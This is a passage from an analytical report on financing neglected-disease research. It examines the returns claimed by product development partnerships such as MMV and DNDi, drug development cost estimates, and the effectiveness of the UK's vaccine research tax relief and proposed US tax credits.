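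Much of the return is also still to come. According to a press briefing republished by ITEdgeNews, the return was $112 per dollar up to 2024, and the products had saved about 8 million lives, a fifth of the total projected by 2040. The rest depends on countries using existing products more widely and on 182 new products becoming available by 2040. Policy Cures Research warns that the benefits won't appear unless donors keep funding the research and health systems adopt the results.

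Discounting, which gives less weight to money the later it is spent or received, reduces the estimate because the research costs come early and most of the benefits come late. At a rate of 3% a year, for example, a dollar spent in 1994 counts as $2.43 in 2024, while a dollar of benefit in 2040 counts as 62 cents. A higher rate would normally reduce the return further. The return is so high because the model uses a generous value for each year of life and adds up the gains over 41 years.

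Up to 2022, the model counts all research funding, including money for basic science and failed products. After that, it counts only the cost of finishing the products projected to succeed. Policy Cures Research argues that the broad count of earlier spending mostly makes up for the later omissions.

The $405 estimate covers all neglected disease research, including vaccines for rotavirus and bacterial pneumonia, so a partnership that quotes it as its own return is counting other people's results.

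Christen and colleagues offer a better guide for one partnership, MMV. They count only drugs that patients had used by 2023, and estimate that MMV's products prevented 1.6 million deaths. MMV received $2.3 billion over the same period, or about $1,400 for each death prevented. Their main result is $13 of benefit for each dollar of research and delivery costs. This falls to $3.84 with an elasticity of 1.5 instead of 1.2. Varying the discount rate from 2% to 5% only moves the result between about $12 and $14.

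The summary misleadingly gives the cost of getting the drugs to patients as $785 million, which is the yearly average over 24 years. The total was $18.8 billion, eight times what MMV received. The lives saved therefore depended on a great deal of spending by health systems as well as on MMV's research.

Part of the gap between $13 and $405 comes from the method. Policy Cures Research divides net benefits by research spending alone, whereas Christen and colleagues also count delivery costs in the spending they divide by. Subtracting MMV's delivery costs from its benefits and dividing by research spending gives about $98 for each research dollar before discounting. If half the gains would have happened without MMV, the return is about $49. Using the lower value of life as well reduces it to roughly $12.

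One of the paper's authors works for MMV and another for the British ministry that funds it, so some caution is sensible. But MMV's research looks well worth the money under all of these assumptions, and its donors can defend it without relying on the $405 figure.

### What the donors' evaluators found

Several governments have commissioned outside reviews of the partnerships they fund. Boulton and colleagues reviewed DNDi, FIND and the European Vaccine Initiative (EVI) for Britain and Germany. They found that by 2011, three years early, DNDi had reached its target of six new treatments, and that FIND had helped five new diagnostics reach registration or WHO endorsement. They recommended long-term funding with few restrictions on how the partnerships spent it.

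The Dutch evaluation covered six partnerships that shared about €100 million from 2015 to 2021. Over those years, 30 of their products advanced by a stage, in addition to the 12 that reached registration. Dutch money covered 3% to 10% of each partnership's spending, so the ministry can claim credit for only a small part of this progress.

The ministry had also assumed that its grants would attract more private investment, but Spit and colleagues found no sign of an increase. Companies mostly took part on commercial terms and contributed limited extra money. This is disappointing because donors often justify PDPs partly by the company money they are supposed to bring in.

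Australia spent A$40 million on FIND, MMV and the TB Alliance between 2013 and 2018. Its evaluators called all three "sound investment decisions", according to DFAT, the Australian foreign ministry. The ministry still opened the next round of grants to competition. A later Australian review, which Spit and colleagues summarize, found that the partnerships offered value for money but could do more to address gender equality.

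These encouraging verdicts are weaker evidence than they appear. The Dutch team had about five weeks to collect data and relied on the ministry and the partnerships to help it find people to interview, although it added some independent experts. Its report on six partnerships also repeats the partnerships' own claims of 375 products in the pipeline and 2.4 billion people reached, the same figures that *Keeping the Promise* gives for 12 partnerships.

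The evaluators could check whether a partnership had carried out its plans and managed its money well, but they had much more trouble measuring its effect on health. Boulton and colleagues write that the number of products delivered is often the only reliable measure, and even that number doesn't show whether patients used the products properly. They asked donors to agree on a common set of measures. Without one, a minister can't easily tell whether a million pounds would do more good at DNDi or at FIND.

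### Failed candidates, closed organizations and unused products

Vaccine research has had some of the most failures. EVI funded 24 combinations of malaria antigens, the parts of the parasite that a vaccine teaches the body to recognize, and took 16 vaccine candidates into Phase I. Three went to other organizations for larger trials, and by 2015 only one was still in development. This doesn't show that EVI was badly run, since it concentrates on early research, where most candidates fail, but after about 15 years its donors had no approved vaccine.

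IAVI and DNDi each received about €19 million in Dutch funding from 2015 to 2021, but none of the 12 registered products was IAVI's. An HIV vaccine is exceptionally hard to develop, and one success could be worth more than dozens of new tests. The donors were paying for a small chance of a very large benefit, and a product count can't show whether that was a good bet.

Drugs also fail late in development. In 2008 GSK and MMV abandoned Dacart, a malaria drug combination, after Phase III trials showed that it caused dangerous anaemia in patients with an inherited enzyme deficiency common in Africa. The loss was expensive, but the trials served their purpose by keeping an unsafe drug away from millions of people.

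Some organizations have disappeared too. OneWorld Health became an affiliate of PATH in 2011, and PATH later absorbed its work. Aeras developed tuberculosis vaccines, but in 2013 a candidate it was testing with the University of Oxford failed to protect South African infants. In 2018 IAVI took over its vaccine programmes and Aeras closed. By then Aeras and GSK had tested M72, the vaccine that the Gates Medical Research Institute is now taking through its final trial. Development of M72 continued after the closure because it had encouraging results, the backing of a large company and a rich foundation willing to fund it.

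FIND nearly failed during a financial and organizational crisis between 2011 and 2013. It then changed its strategy and governance and found more donors, and Boulton and colleagues judged that it had recovered. Donors who withdrew at the first sign of trouble would have given up on an organization that went on to contribute five of the 12 products in the Dutch count.

Other products were approved but reached few patients. DNDi intended artesunate–mefloquine mainly for Asia, but the drug took so long to become available there that it had much less effect than DNDi had hoped. DNDi blamed the delay on its choice of partner to bring the drug to Asia and began looking for other partners. MMV had 16 products on the market by 2023, but only 12 had any sales.

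Christen and colleagues attribute part of this problem to funding, since donors pay for research much more readily than for registration, supply and training. This later work can make a large difference. Bayer's original version of the worm drug praziquantel worked, but it took a cheaper and simpler generic from the Korean company Shin Poong to spread the treatment widely.

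## What a new product costs a partnership

Published estimates of the cost of developing a single new drug range from $43.4 million to $4.2 billion. *Non-commercial pharmaceutical R&D* (Vieira, Kimmitt and Moon, 2021) cites that range and is the first study since Moran's to compare the costs of several nonprofits with those of companies. Some drugs cost more to develop than others, but much of the hundredfold difference comes from which costs each author counted.

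### Direct costs, failures and capital

The simplest figure is the direct cost, what a developer paid for the laboratory work, trials and staff behind one successful drug. This figure is too low because the developer also paid for drugs that failed. Roche's Alzheimer's drug gantenerumab failed a Phase III trial in 2014. Roche tried higher doses in two more trials, with nearly 2,000 patients in 30 countries, and both failed in 2022. Swissinfo's *Why drugs are becoming more expensive to develop* puts the probable cost at several hundred million dollars, although Roche never disclosed it. Roche has to recover that money from drugs that work, so a fuller estimate is total spending divided by the number of successful drugs.

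Economists often add the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere. At 10.5% a year, they count a dollar invested ten years before approval as $2.71. The best-known industry estimate, $2.6 billion per drug, uses that rate and comes from a survey of ten companies. *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases* (Young, Bekele and colleagues, 2020) points out that $1.2 billion of it is the cost of capital.

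More recent American estimates are lower. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* gives an average direct cost of $172.7 million, which rises to $515.8 million with the cost of failures and $879.3 million with the cost of capital as well. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* gives a median of $708 million, after both adjustments, for 38 new drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. The mean is $1.31 billion because a few of the drugs were extremely expensive.

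### DNDi's estimates

DNDi (2019) published the direct costs of eight of its projects and used them to estimate what it would spend on each kind of product.

| Kind of product | Direct cost | With average failures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs, no new formulation | €4–10 million | €4–12 million | NECT, €4 million |
| Existing drugs, new formulation | €4–13 million | €5–32 million | Artesunate–amodiaquine, €5 million |
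| New chemical entity | €44–71 million | €60–190 million | Fexinidazole, €55 million |

These figures include registration and DNDi's management and overheads. They leave out in-kind contributions from companies, which DNDi puts at 12.5% of its total spending. They also leave out studies after registration, the work of getting a drug to patients, and most of the early science, since DNDi often joins only when someone has compounds to screen. The ranges don't cover all eight projects. A four-in-one HIV treatment for children cost €18 million, but the range for its type stops at €13 million.

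DNDi calculated the third column using success rates from a 2003 study of drugs for infections, not its own failures. For human trials, these are the same rates that Pedrique and colleagues assumed. They give a total higher than the column's lower figure of €60 million. They imply 4.6 candidates in Phase I for each registration, which at DNDi's minimum of €4 million each comes to €18.5 million. The later trials cost at least €30 million. Even if all of that went on Phase III and candidates that failed in Phase II cost nothing, failures in Phase III and at registration would raise the €30 million to almost €49 million. That makes €67 million before any laboratory work. The €60 million probably describes a project with very few failures, such as fexinidazole. DNDi says that fexinidazole was luckier than average and that its leishmaniasis projects have been closer to the normal rate.

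Early projections also turned out too low. DNDi's *An Innovative Approach to R&D for neglected patients* (2014) put the cost of a new chemical entity at €30–40 million directly, or €100–150 million including failures. That year DNDi expected to spend €14.2 million on fexinidazole's later trials. By 2019 those trials and registration had cost €43.8 million. Over the same period, the projection for acoziborole's later stages rose from €12.6 million to €30 million.

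DNDi's web page for these numbers, *Transparency of R&D costs*, still gives the 2019 estimates and describes acoziborole, the last of the eight projects, as being in late-stage development. Acoziborole is now registered, so comparing its final cost with the projected €58 million would be a good test of DNDi's forecasts.

### The Portfolio-to-Impact model

Vieira and colleagues used the Portfolio-to-Impact (P2I) model as their commercial benchmark. The WHO-based programme on tropical diseases built it to show funders how many products a given budget might yield. *Funding global health product R&D* (Terry, Yamey and colleagues, 2018) explains that a user enters the number of candidates at each stage, and the model applies an average cost, duration and success rate to every phase. The costs came from an industry sourcebook on clinical trials, and the durations and success rates came from records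 of more than 25,000 candidates for all kinds of diseases. The team then checked its assumptions in interviews with companies, funders and PDPs.

Young and colleagues revised the model and applied it to 538 candidates for neglected diseases. They estimated that developing every candidate until it failed or became a product would cost $16.3 billion in total and produce about 128 products, 73 of them diagnostics. The model divides new chemical entities into two types. A "simple" one works in the same way as an approved drug, while a "complex" one works in a new way.

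P2I's figures are low because it assumes an efficient organization that already has its staff and trial sites, and because it leaves out discovery, manufacturing process development, registration and the cost of capital. It does count in-kind contributions. It also uses the same averages for every disease, so its estimate for a simple malaria drug is the same as for a simple leprosy drug. Terry and colleagues therefore warn against using it to predict the cost of any particular drug.

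As an illustration, the table follows a simple new molecule, using the costs and success rates from Young and colleagues. A candidate that enters preclinical testing has about a one in ten chance of success (0.65 × 0.60 × 0.39 × 0.69), so each success takes 9.5 candidates on average. The last column adds the cost of capital at 10.5% a year, assuming the developer spends the money for each phase halfway through it.

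| Phase | Cost per candidate, $ million | Candidates per success | With failures, $ million | Years from spending to end of Phase III | With failures and capital, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 5.0 | 9.5 | 47.6 | 9.65 | 125 |
| Phase I | 2.2 | 6.2 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 29 |
| Phase II | 5.8 | 3.7 | 21.6 | 4.9 | 35 |
| Phase III | 32.8 | 1.4 | 47.5 | 1.6 | 56 |
| Total | 45.8 | | 130.3 | | 245 |

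The same drug costs $46 million if you count only direct spending, $130 million if you include failed candidates, and $245 million if you also include interest on the money while it is tied up. At an interest rate of 3%, the $245 million would be $155 million. A nonprofit that wants to look thrifty can quote the lowest figure and a company that wants to justify a high price can quote the highest, and both will be correct. Preclinical work is only a ninth of the direct cost but about half of the $245 million, because most failures happen after that stage and money spent then is tied up longest.

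The direct cost of developing a complex molecule is about $60 million, only 31% more than for a simple one. But its chance of success is 2.5%, so each success takes, on average, 40 candidates and $731 million. Including a 10.5% cost of capital raises the total to $1.6 billion. Comparing a partnership with a company therefore requires knowing how often each one's candidates fail, and Vieira and colleagues could not get this information.

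### What Vieira and colleagues found

The researchers began with a 2017 database of products in development for neglected diseases. They took all 16 PDPs in it and added other nonprofit and public organizations that had brought at least one product to Phase III. Of the 48 organizations they contacted, 23 did not reply, 12 declined and 13 took part. Eight of the 13 provided figures, which covered 37 drugs, 19 vaccines and 27 diagnostics.

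The study keeps its contributors anonymous, so readers can't tell which partnerships supplied which costs. It also uses published figures, including some from MMV, the European Vaccine Initiative and the International Vaccine Institute. It leaves vaccines and diagnostics out of the comparison because so few organizations sent data on them that readers could have guessed the source. The comparison therefore covers only new chemical entities, with two to eight cost figures for each phase.

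Vieira and colleagues sent organizations a spreadsheet, but only two returned their figures in that format. To make the data comparable, the researchers assumed that each organization spent evenly over each phase, and converted all figures to 2017 dollars.

| $ million per candidate | Simple, nonprofit | Simple, P2I | Complex, nonprofit | Complex, P2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 10.0 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 10.0 |
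| Phase I | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| Phase II | 4.6 | 5.8 | 12.6 | 6.4 |
| Phase III | 28.9 | 32.8 | 26.0 | 36.1 |
| Total to end of Phase III | 48.8 | 45.8 | 47.6 | 59.9 |
| Approval | 2.9 | Not counted | 6.2 | Not counted |

In the study, nonprofits spent 13% more than the benchmark on simple molecules and 8% less on complex ones. Their totals appear to include the cost of approval, which P2I leaves out. Without that cost, they spent 6% more on simple molecules and about a fifth less on complex ones. With so few projects, either difference could easily be due to chance. The figures for single phases are even less reliable, because some nonprofits combine Phases II and III, as DNDi did for acoziborole, and the study counted a combined trial's duration as Phase II.

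Development took about as long as in the benchmark model. Simple molecules took 9.7 years from preclinical testing to the end of Phase III, compared with 10.9 in the model, and complex ones took 10.9 years, compared with 11.1. Two of the averages for complex molecules are each based on a single project. The preclinical times may also be understated, because the analysis divided shared work among several candidates.

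Vieira and colleagues interviewed 20 people from 12 organizations, who gave seven reasons why nonprofits would be slower than companies and none why they would be faster. The most common reason was waiting for money. *Do costs, timeframes and attrition rates differ*, the longer report on the same study, quotes one person whose project stopped for three months until a funder's next financial year began. Another said that raising the money for a Phase III trial could take two or three years.

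Success rates were the hardest figures to collect. The organizations had no standard way of calculating them, and most had so few projects that one failure would change the rate a lot. Some also argued that a high failure rate can be good if projects fail early, when failure is cheap. The longer report gives MMV's published rates for comparison.

| Share that succeed | MMV | P2I average for drugs |
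|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 50% | 67% |
| Phase I | 70% | 59% |
| Phase II | 76.5% | 38% |
| Phase III | 67% | 59% |
| All four phases | 18% | 9% |

MMV dropped more candidates before human trials than the average developer and lost far fewer in Phase II. At these rates, it would need half as many candidates for each success. That would save more than any plausible difference in salaries, but MMV is one partnership working on one disease, and the P2I average mixes drugs of every kind. For nonprofits in general, the study supports only the conclusion that they spend roughly as much per candidate in each phase as an efficient company does. It can't show what they spend on each drug that reaches patients.

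### Are partnerships cheaper than companies?

In the 2023 edition of *Keeping the Promise*, the PDPs state that they consistently develop products for less than the private sector, and give DNDi's €60–190 million as their example. Health Policy Watch's *Non-profit R&D can successfully bring new treatments for neglected diseases to market* compares the same range with the industry's $2.6 billion.

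Most of that gap disappears when both estimates include the same costs. At the exchange rate Vieira and colleagues used, DNDi's upper figure is $213 million, about a twelfth of the industry's $2.6 billion. Excluding the cost of capital lowers the industry figure to $1.4 billion, between six and seven times DNDi's. The more recent American average, which includes failures but not the cost of capital, is $516 million, or 2.4 times DNDi's figure. Adding 12.5% to DNDi's figure for in-kind contributions lowers that ratio to just over two.

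DNDi argues that the cost of capital doesn't apply to it, because donors pay in advance and expect no return. This accurately describes its accounts, but the donors could have spent the money on something else. A government that paid for mouse experiments in 2009 could have bought malaria treatments for children who needed them that year and could not wait until 2026. A fair comparison includes the cost of capital for both sides or for neither.

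Some of the remaining difference is a real saving. One interviewee put the cost of an employee at half what a drug company pays. Nonprofits also avoid some commercial expenses, such as using a trial to build relationships with doctors who may later prescribe the drug. Another interviewee guessed that contract laboratories and trial companies charge nonprofits about 30% less. That discount helps donors, but the contractor still does the same work for less money.

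DNDi paid the consultants Arthur D. Little to compare its costs with what contractors charge. For similar Phase II and III trials, the consultants found commercial prices of €34–62 million including a 15% profit margin, or about €30–54 million without it. DNDi's costs were €30–45 million. That figure also covers management, which the contractors' prices leave out, so DNDi seems to get good value. The savings are still much smaller than a comparison with $2.6 billion suggests.

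Trial size matters more, and it depends on the disease. Suppose the existing treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one cures 70%. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 90 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 90% and 95%, it would need about 430 in each group. Neglected diseases often have poor treatments, so small trials are enough, whether a partnership or a company runs them. This advantage shrinks as the partnerships produce better treatments. One interviewee recalled that malaria drugs once had to cure 90% of patients at 14 days and now must cure 95% at 28 days.

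Partnerships have often had easier targets too. Many of their products reuse old drugs, and animal tests predict fairly well whether a drug will work against a parasite. But other parts of their work raise costs. Scientists know less about neglected diseases, and trial staff may need boats to reach a village. DNDi also spends about 5% of its budget training and equipping researchers in the countries where it works, which a company testing a drug in Boston wouldn't need to do.

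DNDi also says it abandons projects only for scientific reasons, while companies drop promising drugs that won't sell. This is probably a real advantage, but DNDi overstates it. It shelved acoziborole's backup compounds because other projects were going well, and a good project can also end because its donors run out of money.

Free company inputs are harder to value than the 12.5% figure suggests. Five companies supplied 90% of them, so some projects must have received far more help than others. The inputs may be overvalued because companies may price their employees' time at twice what a nonprofit would pay, but unrecorded discounts have the opposite effect. DNDi also assigns little or no value to a donated compound for a neglected disease. That is a reasonable price, since nobody else would buy the compound for that use, but Anacor still had to pay chemists to make its boron compounds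 before DNDi could choose one.

Selective reporting is a problem with both nonprofit and commercial figures. All eight of DNDi's published projects have now reached registration, so the direct costs cover only successes. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that nonprofits had reasons to send them favourable figures, and the 35 organizations that sent nothing may have had worse ones. Companies rarely publish the cost of a single drug, and a high average helps them defend high prices. As a result, commercial estimates vary widely. Among those that Vieira and colleagues collected, the average direct cost of Phase III is $255 million in one study and $26 million in another, so a partnership can look cheap or expensive depending on which estimate it chooses for comparison.

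Dividing an organization's whole budget by its number of products avoids some of this, because the budget includes spending on failures. The MSF Access Campaign reported that DNDi had delivered six treatments in its first ten years for less than €183 million, or at most about €30 million each. That is near the top of DNDi's €4–32 million range for treatments that reuse existing drugs, as all six did, but the money also paid for 12 new compounds still in development. MMV received $2.3 billion and had 16 products on the market by 2023, or about $144 million each. Part of that money went into unfinished drugs such as ganaplacide, and most of the products were not new molecules.

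Donors can therefore very likely get a new drug for an infectious disease for hundreds of millions of dollars rather than billions. A partnership could plausibly do the work somewhat more cheaply than a large company, but it is unproven that partnerships do so consistently. A donor planning for a new molecule should start from DNDi's €190 million figure rather than its €60 million one, and add the cost of getting the drug to patients.

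Most of the organizations that replied to Vieira and colleagues didn't keep their records in the requested form. Donors could settle much of the remaining argument about costs by requiring partnerships, in their grant agreements, to publish what they spent on every candidate at each stage, including the ones they dropped.

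## Tax relief for companies that research neglected diseases

A government that doesn't want to judge partnerships and their costs can leave the research to companies and refund part of what they spend. From 2003 to 2017, the United Kingdom gave companies an extra tax deduction for research on tuberculosis, malaria and HIV/AIDS. The deduction was called vaccine research relief, although it also covered medicines. Fewer than ten companies a year were claiming it when the government decided to end it.

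### How the UK relief worked

In November 2002 a government working group on access to medicines recommended encouraging companies to do more research on diseases common in developing countries. Hilary Benn, a development minister, presented the relief as a way of carrying out that recommendation, according to Hansard (2003), the parliamentary record. Parliament had already passed the law, but companies had to wait about a year to use it. *Effective long lasting relief*, by Cobb and Moore, explains that the government first needed the European Commission to confirm that the relief didn't break EU limits on state aid to business. The relief applied to spending from 22 April 2003.

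Companies paid UK corporation tax on their profits at a main rate of 30%. The *Corporate Intangibles Research and Development Manual*, written for staff of the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), gives the example of an invented company that spends £4 million in a year on a malaria treatment. The company can deduct the £4 million from its income, like any other business cost, plus another 25% of that sum under the general relief for research by large companies and another 50% under vaccine research relief.

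| | Deduction | Tax saved at 30% | Per pound of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business cost | £4 million | £1.2 million | 30p |
| General research relief | £1 million | £0.3 million | 7.5p |
| Vaccine research relief | £2 million | £0.6 million | 15p |
| Total | £7 million | £2.1 million | 52.5p |

The vaccine relief was worth 15p for each pound of research. The company still paid 47.5p of each pound and had to earn that back from sales or accept the loss.

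A small firm that was losing money had no tax bill to reduce. It could save the relief for a profitable year or swap it for cash, called a payable credit. In HMRC's example, a small firm spends £3 million on an HIV vaccine and makes a loss. Its extra deduction is half of its spending, £1.5 million, and it receives 16% of the deduction, £240,000, in cash. That is 8p per pound of research, about half of what the large profitable company got. The firm receives another £720,000 from the general relief.

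The relief became less generous. The government cut the extra deduction from 50% to 40% in August 2008, and every later cut in corporation tax made the deduction worth less. By 2016 the tax rate was 20%, so the extra deduction saved a large company only 8p per pound of qualifying spending.

Parliament also tried to ensure that the relief paid for new research. Under *Vaccine research relief* (2008), a section of that year's Finance Act, a large company had to declare that the relief had increased the amount, scope or speed of its research, or its spending on it. This was a weak test because a company got the money only if it made this declaration, and it could do so honestly even if the relief had only led it to run the same trial six months sooner.

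### Fewer than ten claimants a year

According to *R&D Tax Credits* (Rao, 2011), a report for the American nonprofit Results for Development, the government had expected 10 to 50 companies to use the relief and increase their research spending by £20–50 million. HMRC's *Research and Development Tax Credits Statistics* (2015) records about ten claims a year from the start, and fewer than ten in 2013–14. Companies made 20,100 claims for research tax relief of all kinds that year, worth £1.75 billion. The vaccine relief cost less than £5 million in every year.

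Small firms lost the relief first. The government halved their extra deduction to 20% in April 2011 and withdrew it a year later. It wanted to increase the general research relief for small firms, but EU rules limited the total relief. *Research and Development Tax Relief*, the government's note on the change, explains that dropping the vaccine relief helped make room for the increase. The vaccine relief, which was for poor countries' diseases, had few users to defend it when the money could go to 7,000 small companies instead.

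The policy paper *Vaccine research relief* (2016) announced that the relief would end for large companies too, from April 2017. It argues that the small number of claims suggests the relief had little effect on companies' decisions. It also argues that direct spending, such as through the Ross Fund, a new public fund for work on infectious diseases, would be more effective and flexible. The government chose direct funding after trying both approaches.

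The small number of claims is weaker evidence than the policy paper implies. A few companies can do a lot of research, and nobody measured what the ten companies that claimed the relief would have done without it. Rao found no information on new projects that resulted from it.

Companies may well have claimed the relief for most of the research they did on the three diseases in the UK. Rao points out that they reported about $42 million of this research in 2008, while the relief cost less than $9.3 million, but a company got back only part of what it spent. At Rao's exchange rate, $42 million was about £22.5 million. Relief on all of it would have cost only about £2.5 million to £3.4 million, depending on whether the rates from before or after the 2008 changes applied.

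More likely, few companies were doing such research and relief of 15p in the pound didn't lead others to start. Companies claimed for about £10 million of spending in 2003–04, £30 million in 2011–12 and £20 million in each of the next two years. Even if the relief had caused all of the increase to £30 million, it would only just have reached the bottom of the government's expected range.

The relief also covered the diseases most likely to attract a company. HIV has many patients in rich countries, and donors buy large quantities of tuberculosis and malaria drugs. A company working on sleeping sickness couldn't claim the relief, even though its potential sales would have been even smaller.

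### The American proposals

In 2009 US Representative Donald Payne sponsored HR 3156, a bill for a much larger subsidy. The biotechnology company Genzyme had proposed the idea. The bill offered a 50% tax credit for research before human trials. A profitable company could also deduct the research from income taxed at 35%, so Rao calculates that it would recover 85% of its costs. Based on companies' 2008 spending, the credit would have cost about $25.5 million a year. The bill went to a House committee and did not become law.

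Supporters of the tax credit believed that some companies wanted to research neglected diseases out of goodwill or to please their scientists, and would do more if it cost them less. They didn't expect the companies to make money from this work. A company that claimed the credit had to give a free licence to a nonprofit research organization or a foreign government in the same year. A partnership could then take over the compound and pay for the trials.

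The credit would have done little for a firm with no taxable profit. Suppose a young biotechnology firm spends $2 million testing malaria compounds on animals. It earns a $1 million credit but owes no tax to use it against, and HR 3156 provided no cash payment. If the firm could save the credit and use it ten years later, it would be worth about $370,000 today at a 10.5% cost of capital. If the firm never made a profit, the credit would be worth nothing. In either case, the firm would still need to find the $2 million for the research. Loss-making AI companies would have the same problem.

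Data on the ordinary US research incentives show the same effect on a smaller scale. *Estimating the Present Value of R&D Tax Benefits in the United States* (Pecoraro, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) found that from 2012 to 2016 the average firm earned 41 cents of tax benefits on paper for each dollar of research, worth 36 cents after allowing for delays in using them. Young, small firms that were losing money got only 23 cents.

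Small firms have shown that they prefer cash to tax credits. A $1 billion US programme for medical research let companies with fewer than 250 employees choose between a tax credit and a grant. Companies took less than $19 million of it, under 2%, as credits. So many companies applied that the average award shrank to about $245,000, and most applicants recovered less than half the cost of their projects.

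Congress had already considered and dropped other neglected disease credits. A bill in 2000 would have given companies a tax credit equal to their vaccine sales to buyers such as UNICEF, so the government would have paid nothing unless somebody developed a vaccine. It stalled because it hadn't gone through the proper channels for tax legislation, and drug companies didn't campaign for it. A few years later, supporters of neglected disease research got these diseases added to a 35% tax credit in a bill on bioterrorism defences. Congress removed the tax incentives before passing that bill, which had also proposed longer patents on unrelated drugs and looked too generous to industry.

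Rao concludes that HR 3156 would mainly have appealed to the few large companies already doing this research. To attract others, a credit would need to cover clinical trials, pay cash to firms without profits, and probably have a rate above 50%. Rao also suggests combining the credit with grants or purchase guarantees. A government would then be paying for nearly all of the research but would still let the company choose the project.

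### How much research a tax credit adds

Economists usually measure companies' response to a research credit by its price elasticity, the percentage by which research rises when its price falls by 1%. Suppose companies would spend £10 million on eligible research without any relief, and the government then refunds 15p in the pound. If the elasticity is 0.5, the 15% fall in price raises research by 7.5%, or £750,000. But the government pays 15p in the pound on the whole £10.75 million, or about £1.61 million. Each pound of relief therefore adds about 47p of research.

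The same steps give a general formula. If the subsidy rate is *c* and the elasticity is *e*, research rises by a fraction *ec*. For each pound that companies were already spending, the relief costs *c*(1 + *ec*). Dividing the added research by the cost gives:

research added per pound of relief = *ec* ÷ *c*(1 + *ec*) = *e* ÷ (1 + *ec*)

A higher subsidy rate adds more research in total but less per pound of relief. With an elasticity of 1, a 15% subsidy adds 87p of research per pound of relief and a 50% subsidy adds 67p, because the government pays the higher rate on the new research as well as the old.

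The formula leaves out the company's other deductions. In HMRC's malaria example, these had already reduced the company's cost to 62.5p per pound of research, so a further 15p reduced it by 24%. But the government also had to fund these deductions on any extra research. Allowing for both effects makes no difference at an elasticity of 1, and at 0.5 it raises the extra research per pound of government money from 47p to 56p.

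Estimates of the elasticity vary widely. Nirupama Rao (not Aarthi Rao, who wrote the 2011 report) and Simcoe review the evidence in *Tax Incentives for Research & Development*. Two earlier surveys put the elasticity at about 1, meaning that each dollar of relief adds roughly a dollar of research. Individual estimates range from 0.4 for French companies to 4.6, the top of one study's range for small Canadian companies. Two studies of the same British data got 1.6 and 4.1 using different methods, so a single published estimate isn't a safe basis for policy.

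Much of the variation comes from company size. In *How effective are R&D tax incentives*, Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues (2025) used company records from 19 rich countries between 2000 and 2021 to measure how firms' research changed when tax rules changed. They followed groups of firms of similar size in the same industry and country. The elasticity was above 1.5 for smaller firms that did relatively little research, and essentially zero for large firms for which research was a core part of the business. These large firms receive much of the tax relief in most countries, so a dollar of relief added only about 60 cents of research overall.

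Appelt and colleagues attribute part of the difference to access to credit. Banks are reluctant to lend against an idea, so a small firm may be unable to pay for a good project until the tax refund arrives. Small firms responded most strongly in their spending on staff and materials, which a lender can't repossess. Small and large firms responded about equally in their spending on machinery and buildings, which a firm can offer as security.

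Their figure of 60 cents assumes an elasticity of 0.5 and a subsidy of 20%, for which the formula above gives 45 cents. Most of the gap comes from how the percentage fall in price is defined. Measuring the 20-cent saving as a share of the new price (80 cents) instead of the original dollar raises the result to 56 cents.

These results weaken the case for a relief aimed at drug companies. Large drug companies do an enormous amount of research, which puts them in the group that responds least. From April 2012, only large companies could claim the UK's vaccine relief, because the government had withdrawn it from small firms, which were more likely to respond.

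They also show that the government's original forecast was unrealistic. If companies were spending about £10 million a year on these diseases, the forecast increase of £20 million would have required them to triple their research in response to a 15% fall in its price. That implies an elasticity of about 13, or about 8 if the price really fell by 24%. Both are far above the highest estimates for small firms.

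These studies all cover research in general, most of which aims at products that people can afford to buy. Tax relief probably has a weaker effect on research into a disease with no paying market, since a lower research cost still leaves the company with nothing to sell at a profit. But a company that works on malaria out of goodwill may have a fixed sum it is willing to lose, in which case a subsidy would let it do more research for the same loss. Nobody has measured whether companies do this.

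### Spending that is not research

A company can also raise its claim without doing more research by reporting existing or unrelated spending as research, which economists call relabelling. Rao and Simcoe describe a study of a large Chinese tax subsidy, which found that companies had relabelled about a quarter of the research spending they reported. They think this is probably an upper limit for countries with weaker incentives and better auditing. The same study found that the subsidy had made companies more productive and was probably worthwhile despite the relabelling.

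The UK has also had serious problems with invalid claims. BDO's *R&D tax relief increases by 11% in 2021-22* reports HMRC's estimate that 24.4% of small firms' claims by value in 2020–21 were wrong or fraudulent, compared with 3.6% in the scheme used mainly by large companies. Some of these claims were honest mistakes, so the figures don't measure relabelling alone. But governments still face an awkward choice, because small firms respond most to tax relief and also make the most invalid claims.

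Vaccine research has also been used as a cover for tax avoidance. Investors in the Vaccine Research Limited Partnership said they had put £114 million into research on vaccines for HIV, flu and hepatitis, about £86 million of it borrowed through the scheme. They reported a loss of £193 million in the first year and claimed £77 million back in tax under the relief for research spending. *No immunity from tax for vaccine avoidance scheme*, published by HMRC, reports that HMRC found only £14 million of actual research and that two tribunals agreed. If the scheme had worked, the public would have paid £5.50 for each pound of research.

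Multiplying the formula's result by the share of reported research that is genuine allows for relabelling. For example, with an elasticity of 0.5, a subsidy of 15% and a genuine share of 90%, a pound of relief adds 42p of genuine research.

### Comparing tax relief with a grant

A grant to a partnership also adds less than a pound of research for each pound spent. Some of the money goes on management and fundraising. Some of the research might have happened anyway, because another donor or a company would have paid for it. On the other side, partners add staff time and compounds of their own. If *o* is the share spent on overheads, *m* is what partners add to each pound of research and *d* is the share of the research that would have happened anyway, then:

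research added per pound of grant = (1 − *o*) × (1 + *m*) × (1 − *d*)

Some of the numbers in the table come from DNDi's accounts. General management and fundraising made up about 15% of its spending in 2025, and everything outside research and access made up 29%. DNDi values its partners' contributions at 12.5% of its spending over the long run. The table's figures for the share of research that would have happened anyway, 10% and 50%, are guesses. For tax relief, the table uses a subsidy of 15%.

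| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| **Tax relief** | | |
| Elasticity | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Genuine share of claims | 96% | 75% |
| Research added per £1 | £1.18 | 7p |
| **Grant to a partnership** | | |
| Overheads | 15% | 29% |
| Added by partners | 12.5% | Nothing |
| Would have happened anyway | 10% | 50% |
| Research added per £1 | 86p | 36p |

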